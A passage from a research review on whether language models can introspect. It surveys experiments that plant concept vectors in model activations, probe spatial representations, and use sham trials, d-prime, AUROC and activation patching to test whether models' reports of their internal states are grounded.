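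Models can also mistake the source of what they "see". In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open vision-language model, while showing it a plain grey image. In some versions of the experiment, the model named the planted concept as the main visible object in about half the trials or more.

Two findings together would support a model's claim to be describing an inner scene. The first is that researchers can read the scene's layout from the model's activations. The second is that the description changes to match when they alter that layout without changing the instructions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out similar evidence for representation in general. If removing information found by a probe makes the model worse at the task, the model was using that information. If correcting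 the activations then fixes a wrong answer, the original state was plausibly a misrepresentation.

If both findings held, "I see an umbrella" would be a grounded report of a spatial layout, with "see" used loosely. They still wouldn't show that the model has a visual experience, or that its layout is a picture rather than a list of positions.

### Does asking a model to imagine change its state?

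Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this by showing Gemma-3-27B a picture of one object and having it write the same sentence about the picture each time. The instructions also told it either to imagine a second object or not to think about that second object. For 95% to 99% of the 150 objects, activations in the later layers resembled the pattern for the second object more closely when the model was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it. Both instructions named the object and the output was identical, so neither the mention of the object nor the model's own text explains the difference. The result shows that the instruction affected how strongly the model represented the object, but not that the model represented it in any particular position.

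In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) got a different result with Qwen3 models trained only on text. They gave the models captions and told them to imagine seeing what each caption described. For each caption, they checked which other captions had the most similar activations, and whether the corresponding photographs also had similar activations in a vision network. The instruction increased this agreement in the activations for the text the models went on to write, but reduced it in the activations for the caption alone.

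When the researchers replaced visual words in the generated text with neutral ones, the agreement fell. These models seem to have "imagined" a scene largely by writing suitable visual details. That may be useful, but it gives the model no inner scene to report beyond what readers can find in the text.

### Reading and moving a layout

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for spatial layouts in the activations of a small Llama 3.2 model. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and with probes they could identify the spatial relation almost perfectly. They then shifted the activations toward a different relation just before the model answered a question about the object's position. The answer matched the new relation in 74.3% of 600 trials. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only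 5% for "behind".

The push may have made the word "above" more likely without changing the cup's position in any internal layout of the scene, so the experiment may not show whether "I see" describes such a layout. The researchers suggest that "in front of" was harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, which would also be expected if the push acted on words. A better test would ask a question that the pushed word doesn't answer, such as which object is now the highest.

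*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) leaves a similar doubt. Its probes also recovered spatial layouts from text. Shifting activations along the directions the probes found changed the probability of the correct word, mostly in the middle layers.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models had to follow a series of movements, reflections and rotations from a starting point and choose the final position without writing any reasoning. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model, a probe accounted for about 40% of the variation in the final position. When the researchers replaced activations in the middle layers with ones that corresponded to a different position, the answers shifted toward the path that matched the replacement. Replacing activations in the final layers had little effect.

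So an internal representation of position influenced these models' answers. But the answer was a position, so the replaced activations may have already contained part of it. An and colleagues also found that many errors on this task were arithmetic mistakes, so the models may have been calculating with coordinates more than following a route through a scene. The same probes detected almost no information about which way a traveller was facing after a series of turns, and the models' answers about this were near chance.

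Models also couldn't always give a position that the probe could read from their activations. The probe did about as well on Llama-3-8B as on Qwen, although Llama answered only 2% of the English questions correctly, compared with 62% for Qwen. A score that low suggests that Llama had trouble with the answer format.

### When the answer doesn't follow the layout

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, used a task that is even closer to asking a model what it sees. The model reads a description in which it faces one object, then turns and sees another, and so on. After a final turn, it has to name the object in front of it, or answer "unknown" if it hasn't faced that way before. People got every question right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 49% right, while Qwen3-VL-32B got 70% when it answered directly and 97% when it could reason in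 writing first.

The researchers say that vision-language models consistently did better than text-only ones, even though the task had no pictures. Their results mostly support this, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 73% and its vision-language counterpart scored 60%.

In most layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes identified the direction and size of each turn more than 99% of the time. They were less accurate about which way the model was supposed to be facing. That information became clearer through the first 20 or so layers and then faded. To find out what determined the answer, Yang and colleagues ran the model on the same text with the last turn reversed, then copied the activations of individual attention heads from that run into the original one. A few heads in the last eight layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer. One attended to all the candidate objects, and others concentrated on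 the object that the model chose. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model partly worked out which way it was facing but often failed to connect that direction with the right object.

One late attention head made the model more likely to answer "unknown". Disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. An answer that looks like a report of having no view of the scene may therefore come partly from a general tendency toward caution.

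*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a similar gap between a model's internal state and its answer. Models were shown an image of a string of characters and had to predict how it would read after a rotation. Their activations were closer to those for reading an image of the rotated string than to those for making the prediction from text alone. Some of that similarity may arise because the first two tasks both included an image, so it is not clear evidence of an inner picture. The activations also did not consistently favour the rotated string over the original as the answer.

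The gap also appears when a model has a real picture to describe. In *CueClash* (2026), a probe recovered the layout of a three-dimensional scene from a vision-language model's activations much more accurately than the model drew it as a map. The probe was trained on the true positions, so it may have corrected distortions in the activations. Still, the model's activations contained more information about the layout than its map showed.

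In the umbrella example, researchers would need to find how the model's activations represent the D's orientation after the second instruction, then reverse that orientation without changing the text. If the model then named something that fitted the upside-down dome instead of an umbrella, its answer would depend on an internal layout. If it still answered "umbrella", either the researchers had changed the wrong part of the activations or the model had found the answer some other way.

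## Planting a known state and asking the model about it

A model's description of its internal state is harder to check than its description of a photograph. If a model writes that its thoughts keep returning to the sea, nobody can simply look up what it was thinking about. Probes help only a little, because each one tests for a single piece of information that a researcher chose in advance.

Researchers can get around this by planting a state themselves, so that they know the correct answer. They choose a concept, add its activation pattern to a running model, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey calls this concept injection.

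### How to plant a concept

To plant "bread", an experimenter first needs the pattern that goes with bread. Lindsey's usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same with many other words and average the results.
3. Subtract this average from the activation for bread, which removes whatever all such requests have in common.
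4. Multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer while the model answers a new question.

In symbols,

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

new activation = old activation + α × v,

where h is the recorded activation and α is the strength. If a layer had only three numbers, and they were (2, 5, 1) for bread and (2, 3, 2) on average, v would be (0, 2, −1). At a strength of 2, the experimenter would add (0, 4, −2). A real layer is much larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it has 4,096 numbers.

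In the new question, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On sham trials, the experimenter asks the same question but injects nothing, to measure how often the model claims to notice a thought that isn't there. Because the wording is identical in both kinds of trial, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the injection.

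### What Claude noticed

Lindsey tried this with 50 random words on nine of Anthropic's Claude models and had another Claude model judge the replies. A reply counted as a success if it made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injected thought, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

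Most injections therefore failed, in several ways. Weak ones usually had no effect on the answer. Strong ones could replace the answer with text about the concept, as when a model injected with "vegetables" wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me." Sometimes the concept affected the wording of a denial, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With injections in later layers, a model might deny detecting anything, write "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then report an injected thought. Lindsey doesn't count such replies as successes, because the model could have noticed the odd word in its own text.

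Lindsey tested whether the injection might only have made the model more likely to talk about bread, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to bring it up. When invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 could mention bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still detected 18% of the injections. Explaining the experiment did matter. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies seemed to describe the planted concept.

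Even a successful reply usually contains much that the experiment cannot verify. When injected with "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported a thought about constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in my processing". It added that someone seemed to have turned the concept on in its mind. The experiment confirms only the injection and its subject. Orion, the Big Dipper and the vividness may all be embellishment, since a model writing about constellations is likely to mention Orion anyway. Opus 4.1 also described emotional reactions to some concepts, which Lindsey could not check.

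A model can also correctly detect an injection but misname it. Lindsey injected random directions, which have no known meaning. They had to be much stronger than the concept patterns to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. The words it reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern and were probably made up.

### Thoughts, text and words the model never chose

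The planted pattern comes from the model's response to text about bread, so injecting it might just make the model misread its input. In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the words of an unrelated sentence. On some runs, the model had to repeat the sentence, and on others it had to say what word it was thinking about while reading. A judge matched the reported word to one of ten options, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Every model got both answers right well above chance. The result seems to depend on the exact prompt, though. Lindsey noticed that the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

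The third experiment resembles the choice-blindness studies, with a swapped word instead of a swapped face. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the answer for it, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. Lindsey then injected "bread" into the model's activations before the point where the word appeared. After this change, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason why it had come to mind.

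Injecting an unrelated concept reduced the denials less, and injecting "bread" after the word had appeared did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended on what it had represented before the word appeared. It was wrong about where the word had come from, but it used the right kind of evidence, because a model that had really been about to say "bread" would have had a similar internal pattern. Injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the middle of the model, which suggests a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

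In the last experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the aquarium pattern more closely than when they were told not to think about aquariums. Even the instruction not to think about them raised the match above its normal level. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded before the last layer, so it had little effect on the words the model wrote.

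*Did I See It or Think It?*, in the experiment described earlier, found a similar effect when Gemma-3-27B imagined an object. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later study of Claude, reports a more demanding case. The study reads activations by finding the words they make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting and worked out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in its activations and then, at later layers, "seven". In these experiments the models changed their internal states on request, but they didn't describe them. Testing whether they could report what they had been thinking about would require a separate question.

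### A general push toward "yes"

Adding a large vector to a model's activations can disturb everything the model computes afterwards, including its choice between "yes" and "no". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this disturbance explained the apparent detections in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected concepts into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's normal preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% with strong injections at the earliest layer.

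They then used the same injections with factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In the most successful setting, injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's "yes" to the detection question was therefore not good evidence of an injected thought.

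*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same model, using the question of whether 1+1=3, but interprets it as evidence that the model was sensitive to the injection. A general push toward "yes" would produce a correlation that high, so Hahami and colleagues' interpretation is more convincing.

Lindsey had also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions during injection, and the model did not say yes more often. But counting answers can miss a shift in the underlying scores, as *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about open models, points out. Suppose the score for "yes" is 10 below the score for "no" on whether the Earth is flat, and only 1 below it on whether there is an injected thought. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". An injection that adds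 3 to both differences has very different effects:

| Question | Probability of "yes" before | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 27% | 88% |

The model would almost always say no to the first question and usually say yes to the second, even though the injection pushed both answers equally. Lindsey's control makes a general bias less likely in Opus 4.1, but the control would be stronger if it compared the scores themselves.

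*Introspection or entropy?* makes that comparison for 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question toward "yes" only 0.01 more than answers to the factual questions, but individual models ranged from about 2.8 less to 4.1 more. The post suggests that injection mainly makes models less certain. A confident "no" moves toward "yes", while a confident "yes", such as the answer to whether the Earth is round, often moves toward "no". If so, even the difference between the two shifts is hard to interpret, because it partly depends on how confident the model was about each question before injection.

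*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that a simple push toward "yes" can't explain every detection. Researchers injected the difference between two concepts into Gemma-3-27B, then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection came from one direction that favoured "yes", the reversed injection should favour "no". Yet for 23% of the pairs made from concepts the model usually detected, it reported a thought both times. A loss of certainty could still explain this result, since a disturbance in either direction could cause one.

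### Questions that a push toward "yes" can't answer

Hahami and colleagues also asked Llama questions that didn't involve saying yes. In one experiment, they showed the model ten sentences and asked which one had an injection. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so always choosing the first sentence wouldn't help. The model's best accuracy was 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. In another experiment, two sentences received injections of different strengths, and the model identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later than roughly the first third of the model's layers. So the model could use information about the injection when the question required it, even though its "yes" answers were uninformative.

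Zou and colleagues' task, described earlier, also has ten possible positions, but the model can answer "none". They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and labelled the positions with digits, letters or words, in normal or shuffled order. Average accuracy on injected trials ranged from 44% for Llama to 66% for Gemma. The models correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of sham trials, although with shuffled digits Llama did so only 13% of the time. Random directions of the same size did not work, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the change. But they kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary tests, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

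In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a scripted first exchange of a conversation, then removed the concept before asking the question. The concept could therefore affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier text. Asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

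Answers to obvious factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, so this wasn't a push toward "yes" on every question. But answers to questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by as much as 26 points, so some of the effect could still come from uncertainty. The explanation raised accuracy in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama-3.3-70B.

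The small Qwen model's activations also contained a signal of the injection when it answered with a plain "no." Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% shortly before the end of the model, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. A model can therefore fail to report an injection even when it has information that supports the right answer.

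### Naming the planted concept

A correct name can be easier to explain without introspection than a correct "yes". If the injection is still active when the model writes "the thought is about", it makes "bread" a likely next word whether or not the model has detected anything, as in the earlier example of the model driven to say "love". *Introspection or entropy?* describes a test meant to separate detection from this effect, in which 14 models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans after an injection of either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". None of them moved significantly more toward "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

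Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this more directly in Gemma-3-27B by keeping the injection the same and changing the question. The model gave the exact word for the planted concept only 3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind, but 31% of the time when asked about an injected thought. It claimed to detect a thought in only three of 972 sham trials, and injections never made it answer yes to any of 100 factual questions whose correct answer was no. The question about thoughts must therefore have affected how the model used the pattern. None of the four other models that could do both tasks named the concept more often when asked about thoughts.

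Gemma identified injected concepts much less often when the picture showed an unrelated object, succeeding on 3% of trials compared with 35% for a blank grey picture. The researchers counted a success only if the model detected the injection, gave a matching name and didn't claim to see the concept. With a differently worded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the object pictures even though nobody had injected anything. When shown an apple, for example, it reported the thought "temptation". It was apparently describing its own associations with the picture as if an experimenter had planted them.

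Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen, removed the injection, and then asked the model which of nine listed concepts had been planted. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. The best prompt produced 1.66 bits, measured shortly before the last layer. With that prompt, the model gave "programming" almost all the probability when it was the planted concept and did nearly as well with "death" and "truth", but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

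The newer Claude results, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also concern naming. The experimenters wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's reply, in which it claimed to have detected an injected thought. With no injection, the most likely continuation was "elephant". When they injected a concept such as "lightning" into the user's message, the model named it in most trials. The injection did not make "lightning" likely at other points in the reply, so the naming wasn't due to a constant push toward the word.

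The experimenters also split each concept's pattern into two parts: a small one containing the directions that tend to make the model say particular words, and the remainder. The small part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation but produced almost all the correct reports. They chose those directions for their connection to words, so the small part should have had some advantage. Because the experimenters supplied the claim of detection themselves, their success rate can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 notices injections more often than Opus 4.1.

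### Hits and false alarms

Comparing these experiments requires both the hit rate (H), the share of injected trials on which the model reports an injection, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of sham trials on which it does so. A greater tendency to say yes raises both rates, so neither is informative alone.

Psychologists studying perception combine the two rates in a measure called d-prime:

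d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.253 and 40% becomes about −0.253. A model with 60% hits and 40% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen injected trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, counting ties as half. The score can be a confidence rating, or 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If a model says yes on 60% of injected trials and 40% of sham trials, the injected trial scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the two tie with probability 0.48. The AUROC is then 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

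If a model always says yes, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. For d′, the two rates are equal and cancel out. (On the normal curve, 0% and 100% are infinitely far from the middle, so researchers replace them with slightly less extreme rates. The table uses 0.5% and 99.5%.)

| The model's answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes somewhat more often after an injection | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
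| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always no | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rarely yes, and never on sham trials | 20% | 0% | 1.73 | 0.60 |

The last row resembles Opus 4.1, if Lindsey's successes count as hits. It has the same AUROC as the first row, but if half the trials had injections, a "yes" from the first model would be right 60% of the time, while a "yes" from the last would almost always be right. A "no" from the last model would be weak evidence that there was no injection, because it misses four injections out of five. Its false-alarm rate of zero is also only an estimate, since a model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

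### A large study that found almost nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied these statistics to eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models questions from ordinary benchmarks and altered their computation, for example by setting activations to zero, scaling them or adding noise. The models then had to say whether anything had changed. The study includes over 78,000 measurements.

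The main analysis combined 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and gave an AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara calculated that any advantage over guessing was probably smaller than 0.15 percentage points. In the smaller comparison of all eight models, the pooled d′ was 0.000. Trying different layers and parts of the network on three models didn't change the conclusion.

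Two models in the eight-model comparison show why sham trials matter. In every usable answer, Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed. Mistral reported a change on 95% of altered trials, which would look excellent if it hadn't also reported one on 90% of sham trials. Many answers from Mistral and several other models were unusable. The main analysis left these out and gave a d′ of 0.004. Counting them as no evidence of a change lowered d′ to −0.122, so the tiny positive result isn't meaningful.

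A null result like this could mean the test was too insensitive, so Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes of one kind. The tuned copy answered correctly on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, with directions not used in training, for a d′ of 5.15. Ferrara also trained probes on the activations of the original models. At the altered layer, the probes distinguished altered from sham trials 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. In later layers, they made no errors on the 48 test examples, so the activations contained information about the change that the models' answers did not reflect.

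In Qwen2.5-7B, the alteration affected the confidence rating that the model gave with each answer, though not the answer itself. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. Confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest result among eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting it, so a replication might find a smaller effect. It isn't clear that the lower confidence was a report of the alteration, because a disturbed model might become less confident about anything.

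Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on this kind of change. A more general conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Zou and colleagues tested models that were no larger, and those models could locate many planted concepts. Ferrara's alterations usually had no nameable content, and Zou and colleagues also found that models couldn't locate random directions. Both results would make sense if untrained models respond mainly to certain meaningful patterns and have no general ability to report changes in their activations.

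### Training a model to notice

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares models at different stages of their normal training. The pre-trained version of Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell injected from sham trials first appeared after preference tuning, and it still appeared when the experimenters left any single subject out of the preference-tuning data.

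Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts, and this training may also lead them to deny noticing injected ones. When the experimenters removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7%. In a separate test, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's computation. This raised detection of concepts absent from the vector's training by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Because the addition was so small, it probably relied on mechanisms Gemma already had.

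Fine-tuning the model itself can have an even larger effect. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports results for seven open models trained to detect injections and tested on 121 new concepts. Before training, none detected more than about 8% of injections. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% and correctly named 71.2%, while Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None raised a false alarm on the sham trials.

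Hahami and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn shortcuts. A model could learn only to recognise the disturbance that injections cause. But the training rewards it for being right about its own activations, which, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, could give part of the model the function of tracking whether someone has changed them. That wouldn't necessarily make the model better at describing its ordinary states.

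## What a model detects when it says its state was changed

Suppose an experimenter injects the concept "bread" into a model, and the model correctly says that it detects an injected thought. It could have arrived at this answer in at least three ways.

The model may represent its own state, so that its "yes" comes from activations that stand for the fact that its processing has changed. Or it may register only that something is unusual, without distinguishing an oddity in its activations from one in the text. It is also possible that a direct pathway turns the disturbance into the word "yes", much as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. The answer could then reliably follow the disturbance without being a report of it.

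Sham trials can't separate these explanations, because all three predict more "yes" answers after an injection.

### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the injection layer, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the sham trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

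The models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at detecting the injection. At its best layer, Llama detected 32% of the injections but correctly named only 13%. Qwen never correctly named more than 14% at any layer. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. It may be Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when told to name a word. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% for the same request. Both models' other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things.

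Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something happened without access to what it was. They argue that if the model had access, even its wrong guesses should be related to the planted concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Their scoring weakens this argument because they told the judge to count related concepts as correct, so "cake" would probably never have appeared among the wrong guesses. The low rate of correct names despite this lenient scoring is better evidence for their conclusion.

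The timing of the guesses also supports their conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. Qwen's first word often made clear whether it had detected an injection. The injection continued while Qwen wrote, which gave the injection time to push Qwen away from "apple" and toward the planted concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many thoughts as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

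Another experiment changed the model's scripted reply to the instructions from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This reply alone never led to a false alarm. When there was also an injection, the reply helped Qwen name the concept more than it helped Qwen detect the injection, raising the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and the detection rate by up to 11.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar separation in Gemma-3-27B. The model was best at detecting injections in the middle layers. When the experimenters wrote the claim of detection for it, so that it only had to name the concept, its accuracy kept rising as the injections moved to later layers.

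Content-agnostic detection can still depend on the concept, just as a smoke alarm may respond more readily to burnt toast than to a candle but makes the same sound for both. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the same model named the planted concept far more often when asked about an injected thought than when asked for the first word that came to mind. That result is harder to reconcile with a complete separation between detecting a change and identifying the concept.

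Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection without identification still fits some theories of human introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which, as they interpret it, people really can detect that something is unusual but invent the explanation. Someone who has slept badly might correctly notice that their mood is off and then blame the weather. The comparison works less well for the detection than for the invented explanation. Invented explanations are typical of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, but their shoppers didn't notice anything unusual about how they had chosen the stockings.

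### Hands, cows and other models

Even if detection is content-agnostic, it might not concern the model's own state. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections rarely changed answers to ordinary factual questions. They then asked stranger questions, presented in the same way as the one about injected thoughts. With strong injections at layer 30, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it had hands it could feel. In 16%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it always answered that question correctly without an injection. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that layer, so a readiness to accept strange claims explains some of the detections but apparently not all.

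They also showed the models a transcript of a researcher talking to another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, an injection into the answering model made it say yes about the other model as often as about itself. Since it had no evidence about the other model, its answers about itself at those layers are also suspect.

At some early layers, Qwen did answer yes much more often about itself than about another model. An earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its state. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew that interpretation because the question about the other model used a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself with an equally long prompt, it detected few injections at those layers too. With a shorter question about another model, a gap often remained, but it depended so much on the wording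 that they no longer rely on it.

### The gaslight condition

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from unusual input. Lindsey's experiment has only normal and injected trials, so "something changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a gaslight condition, with no injection but a prompt that pushes the model toward a concept. For example, the model may be told that it is obsessed with apples and can't stop thinking about them. A model that detects injections specifically should report none in this condition, but one that registers anything unusual might report an injection.

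In one version, the model could choose only between "injected" and "not injected". In another, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how often each model claimed an injection.

| Model and available answers | No change | Real injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two answers | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two answers | 20% | 36% | 33% |
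| Llama-3.1-8B, three answers | 17% | 29% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three answers | 12% | 40% | 17% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for the gaslight prompt as for a real injection. But that test allowed only two answers, so a model that recognised the manipulation had no way to say so. The version with three answers is fairer, but the smaller Llama still reported an injection about as often for gaslight prompts as for real injections. The larger Llama did somewhat better, correctly identifying 40% of real injections but attributing 38% to the prompt.

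Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to something unusual rather than to injections in particular. However, the larger Llama also answered that nothing had happened on 55% of the gaslight trials, although the prompt contained instructions to obsess over a concept. A model that misses those instructions may just be bad at this kind of classification, in which case its mistakes reveal little about what it can detect in its activations. Singh and colleagues also couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

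The gaslight results show how a correct "yes" can be only partly grounded. A model's report that it detects an injected thought may depend on whether something is unusual, but not on whether a thought was injected.

### What second-order computation requires

Singh and colleagues wouldn't accept even a perfect score with three possible answers as sufficient evidence of introspection, because they use the term in a strong sense that requires second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another of the model's states. This is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. A computation doesn't qualify just because it takes an internal state as its input, since every layer after the first does that. For example, a model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on its internal states, but its judgment is about the review rather than those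 states.

One of their examples uses the norm of an activation, which is its length as a vector. If an activation consisted of the numbers 3 and 4, its norm would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding a large concept pattern usually increases the norm. Suppose a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds a threshold. Its output could meet Lindsey's first three criteria (accuracy, grounding and internality) even if the rule doesn't represent the activation as an activation. Singh and colleagues compare such a mechanism to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. The bend varies with the temperature, but calling it a representation adds little unless something uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

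Singh and colleagues' other example is reflection in programming. An ordinary program might add two values. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, for instance that one of them is text rather than a number, and act on it. Language models always use their activations, as the ordinary program uses its values. They ask whether models also represent their activations, as the reflective program represents its values.

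They suggest several kinds of evidence, none of which would be conclusive. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the abnormality from the cue that usually accompanies it, by testing large norms without an injection and injections without a large norm.

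Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same size as the concept patterns. Qwen found the right position 0.8% of the time, Llama 6.7% and Gemma 0%, compared with 48%, 72% and 84% for concept patterns with the same labels. The models reported a change no more often with random directions than with no injection, which counts against the explanation that they simply detect when the norm passes a threshold.

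Ferrara points out that controls of this kind match the size of the two changes but not how much each disrupts the model. A random direction may fade in the later layers, while a concept pattern of the same size continues to affect them. Zou and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out a simple rule that responds to disruption in later layers.

### Activation patching and the default "no"

Singh and colleagues say that deciding between these explanations will ultimately require evidence about how models are organised internally. Much of that evidence comes from activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on the same prompt with and without an injection and saves the activations. They then run the model again, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones and letting the rest of the computation continue.

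Researchers can copy a component's value in either direction between the injected run and the normal run. If a model says "yes" after an injection but "no" when the component's value from the normal run is copied in, the "yes" depended on that component's response to the injection. Copying from the injected run into the normal run tests whether that response is enough to produce a "yes" without an injection.

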